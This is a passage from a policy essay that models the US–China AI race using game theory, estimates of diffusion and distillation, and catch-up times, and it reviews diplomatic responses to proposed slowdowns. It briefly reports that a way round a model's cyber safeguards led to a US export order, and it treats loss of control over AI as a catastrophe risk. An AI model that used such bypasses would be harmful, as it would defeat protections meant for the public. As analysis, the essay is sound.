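| The front-runner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races, so both race | 0.33 to 1 | below 0.40 |
| They pause together or race together, depending on what each expects | 1 to 1.27 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Both pause | above 1.27 | above 0.59 |

Roussel and colleagues call the situations "worlds". Preemption covers the first two rows, where both states race. Trust covers the third row and Safe Harmony the last. A fourth world, Subversion, appears when the gap is wider. If the laggard has only a 10 per cent chance of winning and *W* is 1, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races unless *C* is at least 2. Racing nearly doubles the laggard's small chance of winning, and its own recklessness adds less than 3 percentage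 points to the risk because it so rarely wins.

A distant laggard behaves differently in other models. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard may give up one technology in return for the leader's other discoveries, but when the rewards of being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is of certain sizes. So parties to an agreement cannot assume that an outsider far behind them is either harmless or reckless.

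The table partly supports the original argument, because every threshold falls when the winner's advantage falls. But the results also depend heavily on how much states fear catastrophe. A state that thinks human extinction would be several times as bad as victory would be good has no reason to race in any row. Other states may fear extinction less, or think racing is less likely to cause it. If the laggard believed that racing brought the same head start with only a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would keep to a pause only if *C* were at least 14.

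The model's "moratorium" is also closer to pacing than to a halt. Even when both states pause, one of them still wins, with perfect safety, so neither gives up its chance at the prize. The formula may therefore underestimate how tempting it is to break a ban that postpones the benefits for everyone.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a trust problem, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears being left behind. Inspectors can largely solve a trust problem, because neither side wants to cheat a partner that is keeping its word. They can only report cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement also needs penalties or payments.

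Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, and Robin Young all regard the AI race as a trust problem. Roussel and colleagues summarise them as arguing that a race increases the danger of great-power war and of losing control of AI so much that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. On this view, strategic value does not undermine restraint, because a system powerful enough to give one country supremacy is also powerful enough to escape its control.

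Whether this argument works depends on how much worse losing control of a system becomes as the system becomes more valuable. *C* is the ratio of the harm from losing control to the system's value. If both double, *C* and the incentive to defect stay the same. If the worst outcome is already human extinction, the harm can hardly grow while the value keeps rising, so *C* falls and the incentive to defect grows.

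The argument is stronger if racing is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent instead of 15. In the model this also doubles the head start, because both come from the precautions that a racer skips. With *W* = 1 and the same gap between the states, a race is then certain only when *C* is below 0.5, rather than below 1. The range of *C* in which the outcome depends on trust grows from 1–1.27 to 0.5–1.8. Cheating a partner that has paused becomes more dangerous, but so does pausing alone, because a rival that races gets further ahead. More dangerous capabilities can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust problem, as Katzke and Futerman claim, but they do not by themselves make the states trust each other.

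A capability's strategic value and its danger may also emerge at different times. A model that finds software flaws has immediate military uses, even if losing control of it could not threaten humanity. The temptation to race would then be strongest for capabilities that are already useful as weapons but do not yet frighten their owners.

Roussel and colleagues think the fear is growing. They cite the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Their evidence also covers only the perceived harm of a catastrophe, and the perceived advantage of winning may have grown just as fast. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests a *W* close to 1.

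It is hard to tell from a description which game the players are in. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to match 604 strategic AI risks with six standard games. Each risk fitted about three games on average, though the model had been asked to classify inclusively.

Greater risk may not always produce more restraint. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Domingos and Han had pairs of people choose between safe steps and faster, unsafe ones. Unsafe steps raised the chance that the winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In theory, the most common strategy should have been to play unsafe throughout at 10 per cent, to start unsafe and then copy the opponent at 60, and to start safe and then copy at 90. But the players' behaviour did not differ clearly between 60 and 90 per cent.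 Their unsafe choices were linked instead to the opponent's last move, their own first move and whether they were ahead. Only the winner faced the risk, so the study does not test a shared catastrophe, but it suggests that an unsafe start can matter more than the size of the danger.

### Racing and pacing over time

Developers can keep adjusting their speed as they watch their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that do this and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China.

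Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits has some chance of happening per unit of time. This chance, called the hazard, does not fall as the company gets further above the threshold. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

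Because the hazard may change along the way, the authors convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make a race from the safety threshold exactly as profitable. They then find three ranges:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the companies cannot sustain pacing in which they advance together at the speed of safety.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each company races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.
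- Above (1 − *g*)α, their pacing strategy is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so at a constant hazard of 0.9 companies can keep pacing without a contract. If their own capability becomes more valuable, raising α to 3, the cutoffs rise to 1 and 1.5, and racing is the only possible outcome at the same hazard.

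But if the loser also has more to lose, with β rising from 1 to 2, the lower cutoff returns to 0.5 and pacing is possible again. Each company's progress now cancels more of the other's profit, so both gain less when they advance together. Faster safety work helps even more. With α = 3 and β = 1, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.5 and 0.75, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium at the same hazard of 0.9.

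Under the pacing strategy, the leading company stops or slows down until its rival, which is racing, catches up, and then they advance together. A government that insists on keeping its lead cannot follow this strategy. Even under this strategy, both companies race if capability is too far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and a rival may see only the released ones. If the delay between internal use and release is *L*, a company that secretly races builds a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest delay at which pacing can hold. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, it is about 0.61 of the model's units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, it falls to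 0.09, so the parties must be able to detect cheating sooner when a capability seems less dangerous.

The paper concludes that companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes. If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains an equilibrium however long the delay. Below the lower cutoff, no amount of transparency makes pacing an equilibrium.

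### Why knowing more about rivals can make a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, published as a report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

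The authors solve the model for three levels of knowledge. When µ is 2, so that capability matters more than recklessness, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
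| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Higher enmity makes every race with a positive risk more dangerous, as we would expect from the argument about strategic value. Knowing where teams stand also increases the danger, because a leading team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing about its own chances is less willing to take that risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result depends on decisiveness. When capabilities are public, states far apart in capability compete less, while states close in capability compete harder. In the high-enmity case they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6, and less dangerous when *m* is below 6.

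The paper's historical cases differ on whether knowing a rival's progress slows a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States had built 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate knowledge might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly demonstrated real Soviet progress and made the Americans speed up. The paper attributes the difference to the size of the gap, which is easier to judge afterwards than at the time.

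These findings are consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's. In the two older models, a team chooses its precautions once, so it can learn how close the race is but cannot respond if a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies keep watching each other, and a company that sees its rival speed up can do the same. Knowing whether a rival is keeping its promise supports restraint, but knowing that the rival is only just behind may undermine it. An evaluator inside a company could report that the company had kept to the agreed limits without revealing exactly how capable its models are. An outsider has no such evaluator, so the parties must guess both its speed and its position in the race.

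### A third player who ignores the danger

Extra teams usually make the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model more dangerous. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness, because more competitors then make it less likely that a weak, reckless team will win. Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging teams to merge. Suppose five bitter rivals all know one another's capabilities. If four of them merge into a team no stronger than any other, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 per cent, and the remaining outsider keeps it from falling further.

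Roussel and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work, though they expect extra players to reduce the scope for a pause. The following extension of their model is reasoning, not a published result. With *W* = 1 and the same head start and risk from racing as before, two equally capable states each keep to a pause if *C* is at least 0.67. The extension adds a third, equally capable state that thinks the danger is imaginary and always races.

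If the first two states pause, the third wins half the time. Each of the two now keeps to the pause only if *C* is at least 2. Breaking the pause adds less danger than before, because some of the defector's wins would otherwise have gone to the third state, which was racing anyway. With *C* at 1.5, two states could sustain a pause on their own, but it would fail with the third state racing.

A weaker outsider does much less damage. If the third state would win only 9 per cent of the time while the other two paused, those two need a *C* of 0.86, only slightly more than they would need without the third state. Their restraint also still lowers the chance of catastrophe, which is 15 per cent when all three states race. If the two pause, it falls to 7.5 per cent with the strong outsider and 1.4 per cent with the weak one.

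The effect is harsher in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the hazard depends only on the most advanced developer. Two companies' pacing keeps everyone at the safety threshold until a third company that always races reaches the front. After that, the two would lose profits by slowing down without lowering the hazard. The fear that had kept them pacing no longer has any effect, and both race however high the hazard is.

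An outsider can therefore break an agreement without winning, if the parties expect it to be near the front and believe that nothing will slow it down. If they overestimate it, as the US Air Force overestimated Soviet missiles, they may give up a restraint they could have kept.

### Models as strategic assets

Governments have begun to treat some AI models as assets to keep from foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), described an "export control directive" that covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign-national employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers rather than sort them by nationality. National Law Review's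 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government cited national security without giving details, and that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way round the safeguards. The company replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without an explanation.

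The directive's terms suggest that the government cared about who had the capability as well as about misuse. An American criminal could use a way round the safeguards just as well as a foreign one, but the directive distinguished between people by nationality. Gold also reports that officials had considered using the executive order of 2 June to ban foreign nationals from working on such models, though the ban never reached a draft. But export-control law is designed to deal with foreigners, so officials may simply have used the power they had. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had earlier declared a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards for military uses of its models. The directive is limited evidence of a settled policy because it was short, gave no explanation and applied to only one company.

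The order's effect on other countries does not depend on its motive. A foreign company that had built its products on Fable 5 lost the model overnight and had no say in when it would return. The company's government now has a stronger reason to want a frontier developer of its own. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, such an order raises *W* for every state that depends on foreign models, because coming second is worse when the winner can't be relied on to share.

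## How fast outsiders catch up when the leaders slow down

Amodei's condition for slowing down is that China must not overtake in the meantime, which seems to mean that a six-month lead allows a six-month halt. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead America would need to slow down, and getting no clear answer.

The rule does not account for diffusion, the flow of methods, data and model outputs from leaders to followers. Once a leader stops, followers soon have little left to copy from it. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. But followers also do their own research, so how long a halted leader stays ahead depends on how much that research contributes to their progress.

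### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Gan puts both sources of progress into one equation. The leader's capability is F and the follower's is F_B, on a scale where 0 is a model that automates machine learning engineering and 1 is a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. After *t* months the follower's speed is

a_B × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research, and the rest is diffusion:

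- a_B is the starting speed of its own research, for a follower whose models can already automate machine learning engineering.
- e^(γt) is the growth of its research capacity as it acquires chips. In the paper's scenario this doubles every year.
- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the help it gets from its own models, which grows tenfold between 0 and 1.
- δ is the rate at which diffusion closes the remaining gap, about 10.6 per cent a month. If the follower overtakes the leader, this part of the equation becomes zero.

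Suppose that the leader halts and the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, a. If the gap is G, the follower moves at a + δG. Its speed falls as the gap shrinks, because there is less to copy. The decline is exponential, at rate δ, and the speed has fallen to a when the gap reaches zero. The follower therefore catches up after

time = ln[(a + δG)/a] / δ = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

In the paper's scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader, with a gap of 0.0585. At first, its own research adds 0.0014 a month and diffusion adds 0.0062. Its progress then slows, and the formula gives about 16 months to catch up, with half the gap closed in the first five. If it kept its starting speed, it would catch up in about 8 months. (The leader covered the same distance in six because it was accelerating.)

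Gan's own figure for the catch-up time is 12 months, because the follower's research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. Gan took both this figure and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted a and δ to them. The fitted model implies that diffusion must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The paper is a preprint, and its inputs are assumptions. Its scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so the 12-month figure does not apply to a halt by today's developers.

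The model is more useful for showing how much depends on where a follower's progress comes from. Each follower below starts six months behind:

| Initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed, compared with the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The follower in the last row has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. It started late, but once the leader halts, it catches up in only 4.4 months because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. A six-month lead can therefore last less than five months or a year, depending on the follower.

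### A leader that slows without stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping still gives the follower something new to copy. In the simple version of the model, if the leader moves at a constant speed ν, its lead settles at (ν − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. At that point, the leader adds as much to the gap each month as the follower closes. The follower never overtakes as long as ν is at least as large as a.

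The lead can still become dangerously small. If the leader later has to halt, the follower will catch up in ln(ν/a)/δ months. With the paper's starting values, that is about 14 months if the leader had been moving at half its initial full speed, and about 7 months at a quarter. At a tenth of full speed, the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, and eventually loses the lead.

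In the full model, the leader must keep speeding up because the follower's research is growing. Even so, Gan finds that the leader can stay ahead by giving about 0.86 per cent of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If it gives only 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. A leader close to the minimum would have almost no time to respond to a surprise, and nobody could measure a rival's research accurately enough to set the share so precisely.

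### How far behind China is

China's lag behind the United States is the best documented. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculates how long ago the best American model last scored at or below the level of that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. In data to December 2025, the lag averages 7 months and ranges from 4 to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023.

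Later estimates are mostly close to this. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the lag could grow to nine months. The lag can also differ by skill. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI claimed that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American ones, but a US–UK government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

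All these comparisons depend on which models the public can see. In a December 2026 analysis, the newsletter ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Its author personally estimates that this adds two months to the American lead. If the true lead is nine months, a halt could last longer than the public record suggests. But the part of the lead that comes from unreleased models can change without any outsider noticing.

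The lag also does not measure how long China would need if it could not copy. ChinaTalk recounts an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between computing power and capability, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used the limited evidence on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, including experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to estimate that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months this way.

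That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, which is close to the observed lag. The match only weakly supports the estimate, because the observed lag was already public when the institute made it. ChinaTalk suspects copying is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to benefit from being behind. Leading laboratories bought training data and practice tasks at a premium, and a follower can also wait until these become cheap.

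The 16-fold figure provides a rough check on Gan's scenario, where the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. A sixteenth is about 6 per cent, and because Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a follower with that share would work at a quarter of the leader's speed. If it were six months behind, it would catch a halted leader in about nine and a half months instead of 12. This is still much longer than six months, but it suggests that the paper's main scenario may overstate how long the lead would last.

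### What followers copy

Much of the spread of AI capabilities requires no access to anyone's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct methods from public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade other laboratories to work on it.

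Knowing what works also saves money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest went on experiments and other research. A competitor that learns which methods succeeded can skip most of the failures. This saving ends when the leader stops making discoveries, so it makes sense for diffusion to fade in Gan's equation, though the exact rate is harder to defend.

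Leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the successful ones. American firms use more than half of their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Distillation lets a follower skip this trial and error by training on the finished solutions. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. The experiment shows that distillation works, but not how much anyone has gained by distilling American models.

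Two disclosures by Anthropic are the main evidence of large-scale copying. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts (Toner 2026, testimony to a US Senate committee). In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk reports that one Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. The increase between the two disclosures may reflect better detection as well as more copying.

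Anthropic has reasons to stress distillation, since it competes with these firms and argues in an essay about 2028 for tighter export controls and for disrupting distillation. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and some evidence comes from China. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told his staff in July to stop distilling other companies' models and, according to Hindustan Times, acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* mentions another reported motive, to avoid angering the White House.

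American companies have since made copying harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic claims early evidence shows a 90 to 99 per cent fall in the data that distillers collect, but it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. The distillers' progress may also fall by less than their data does, since they may keep the most useful examples.

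The first signs of an effect appeared in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, partly because of these safeguards. A new American rule on renting chips abroad threatened further delay, so the two causes will be hard to separate. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to take effect at different times. Distillation helps refine existing models, so blocking it hurts soon, while a chip shortage hurts most when a developer trains a large new model from scratch.

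In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it only to 13.3 months, partly because slower growth takes time to have an effect. Defences against distillation could lengthen a halt considerably if they work as claimed and distillation is the main channel of diffusion, but researchers disagree about whether it is the main channel.

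### Followers who need less help

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the larger gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Chinese developers could also pay Chinese experts to write training data. They prefer distillation because it is far cheaper, and Beren's company, Zyphra, shares that preference. On this view, blocking distillation would raise their costs more than it would lower their capability.

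Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the distillation campaigns described in Anthropic's February report "very mixed". The number of messages is a poor measure of how much a developer learned from them. Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, which it attributed to changes in the model's architecture. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also concludes that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress.

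These objections weaken the 6.5-month estimate for distillation more than they weaken the case for diffusion as a whole. A laboratory that distils nothing may still read the leader's papers and hire the leader's staff. But if followers make most of their progress through their own efficient research, they are closer to the lower rows of Gan's table and would catch up with a halted leader sooner.

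The strongest sign that followers are efficient comes from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. It estimated in September that the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. That is far from certain, because copying can also make followers faster than the leader, but only until they catch up. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy.

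ChinaTalk doubts that a shortage of chips makes Chinese labs better at finding efficient methods, citing an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch that labs with more computing power can run more experiments. Efficient methods invented in China also spread to American companies, which can use them on far more chips. During a halt, however, a leading company could not use these methods to build stronger models, so they would help only its customers and its safety researchers.

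### Limiting research or delaying release

The follower's speed also depends on what the leaders give up. ChinaTalk compares two options the United States could adopt without China. One would limit research inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. The other would let companies keep building at full speed but make them wait longer before releasing each model. Chinese developers seem unlikely to slow down voluntarily in either case. NDTV Profit reported that they released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging restraint.

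Limits on research slow the frontier itself. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. The Institute for Progress's figures can illustrate this. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months. American developers that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three months of their lead. If distillation halved the lead in both cases, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about five.

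A cap on growth would set the United States back more. If American computing power stayed fixed while China's kept doubling, the United States would lose another three months of its lead with each doubling. The effect of restricting the use of AI in research is harder still to estimate, because nobody knows how much AI will speed up a developer that is free to use it.

During a release delay, by contrast, companies keep building stronger models but withhold the outputs that followers copy. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and Chinese developers match it six and a half months later, in mid-July. If the company instead holds the model until July, developers who depend on copying will match it around the following January. The gap after public release is still six and a half months, but the company's actual lead is about a year.

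Delaying a model's release protects it from copying, but only preserves its lead for a limited time. If Chinese developers could reach the same level in 13 months without copying, a year's delay would leave the American model only about a month ahead when it came out. A delay of more than 13 months would let the Chinese developers release theirs first. They could catch up even sooner, because delay doesn't stop knowledge from spreading through hiring, rumour or theft.

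The main benefit of a delay is time to prepare for misuse. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* warns that whatever worries people about the most powerful American models will arrive from China about six months later. Delaying the American release could postpone the Chinese version too, giving hospitals or power companies longer to repair flaws that people could use either model to exploit.

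But a delay, like Musk's idea of keeping new capabilities from the public, does little to stop a company from losing control of a model it has built but not released. It also makes secret racing easier, as Fudenberg and Koh showed with their model. A long delay would therefore need evaluators inside the companies, and possibly some way to assure Beijing that the unreleased models were not advancing too fast.

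### When slowing down at home raises the danger

A leader that slows down can make the world less safe even if it keeps its lead. Gan tested several domestic rules while the follower raced at full speed. One slows development whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe would exceed a set limit. Another makes researchers use a model from a fixed number of months earlier to help with their work. If the follower is ignored, these rules lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively, but they raise the global chance when the follower is racing.

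The result depends on what happens when one country reaches the end of the capability scale. Gan's main case assumes that this ends the danger from both countries, for instance because the winner intervenes to stop the other. The alternative is that both continue to the end. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in each case:

| What the leader does | If the first arrival ends the danger | If both continue to the end |
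|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Caps monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Gives 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Halts for 12 months to do safety research | 29% | 94% |

The risk ceiling and the older-model rule slow the leader mostly near the end, where the danger is greatest. This gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level before the leader finishes, and its contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the older-model rule. A halt at the start delays the leader while both countries' models are less dangerous, but the follower has caught up by the time the leader starts again.

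ChinaTalk and Gan therefore agree that some limits on research would leave the leader ahead, but they measure success differently. A government that judged the older-model rule only by whether it kept the lead would call it a success, even in the case where it raises the risk. But if both countries continue to the end, a race would almost certainly end in catastrophe anyway, so neither rule raises the risk much. The claim that domestic pacing can backfire thus depends on the belief that an early American victory would make everyone safe.

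The follower's safety work matters just as much. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. If both countries continue to the end, a 12-month halt by the leader leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe. This falls to 62 per cent if the follower learns at the leader's full-speed rate, and to 47 per cent if it keeps learning at the slower rate but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that blocks the copying of its models would therefore have good reason to publish its safety research, as long as the research did not also help the follower build stronger models.

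## Foreign laboratories and their governments

In Gan's scenario, the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, and many people in Washington expect the same of China. No government is known to have tested this by offering Beijing a joint limit on the pace of AI development. Chinese officials and commentators have attacked the slowdown that American executives proposed, but we can't infer from this how they would answer an offer of equal limits.

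### Refused or never asked

The White House Accord and Amodei's limits for democratic countries both left out Chinese developers. Amodei hoped to bring China in later, but he also supported export controls on advanced chips and stronger measures against distillation in his essay, according to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A Chinese official reading the essay would have seen both an invitation to slow down and a plan to keep China behind.

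The American government has not made a better offer, because it does not want a slowdown itself. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi did not confirm this in his public remarks that day. He said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, which neither proposes a slowdown nor rules one out.

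The evidence that Chinese developers refused to slow down is weaker than it looks. Nikkei Asia reported that they released 16 models in a single month, which shows that they were in no hurry to follow Amodei's advice. But a model released around the time of his essay must have been in training before he published it. NDTV Profit also relays Nikkei's report that a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected the idea of pacing and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. This objection is about who would control AI during a slowdown, not whether AI is safe, and it is one employee's view.

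The Chinese foreign ministry responded on 14 September, when its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI. According to the Global Times, he was answering a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Guo rejected the portrayal of China as a threat but did not mention the pace of development in the quoted remarks.

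Later statements were friendlier. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, according to the state news agency Xinhua in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 16 November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, opposed political or ideological divisions in developing and governing AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). Both statements leave room for an agreement, but little for one that democracies design among themselves and then extend to China.

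### The Chinese case against a slowdown

The Global Times article argues that the leading American companies want to make a temporary lead permanent. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the companies were trying to convert "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said established companies could absorb the cost of testing and audits, while later entrants would struggle to do so.

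The newspaper also compares the companies' words with their conduct. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market and had committed to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month.

A state newspaper has an obvious interest in this argument, and all the Chinese analysts it quotes support the argument. But some Americans make the same point. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to suit themselves. However, the companies' record is more mixed than the newspaper suggests. According to Roytburg, Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. A company that would rather avoid a race may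 also buy chips if it expects its rivals to keep racing.

The objection about relative position is harder to answer. A limit that slows everyone equally leaves the leader in front. Under the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits for its rival to catch up. Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies should instead keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. A Chinese government that fully shared his fears could still reject those terms.

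China's own proposals focus on access to AI. At a Shanghai conference in July, Xi promoted open-source AI and warned that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That month China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If Beijing accepted an agreement restricting model sharing, it would have to explain that decision to governments it had promised wider access.

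### What China has already accepted

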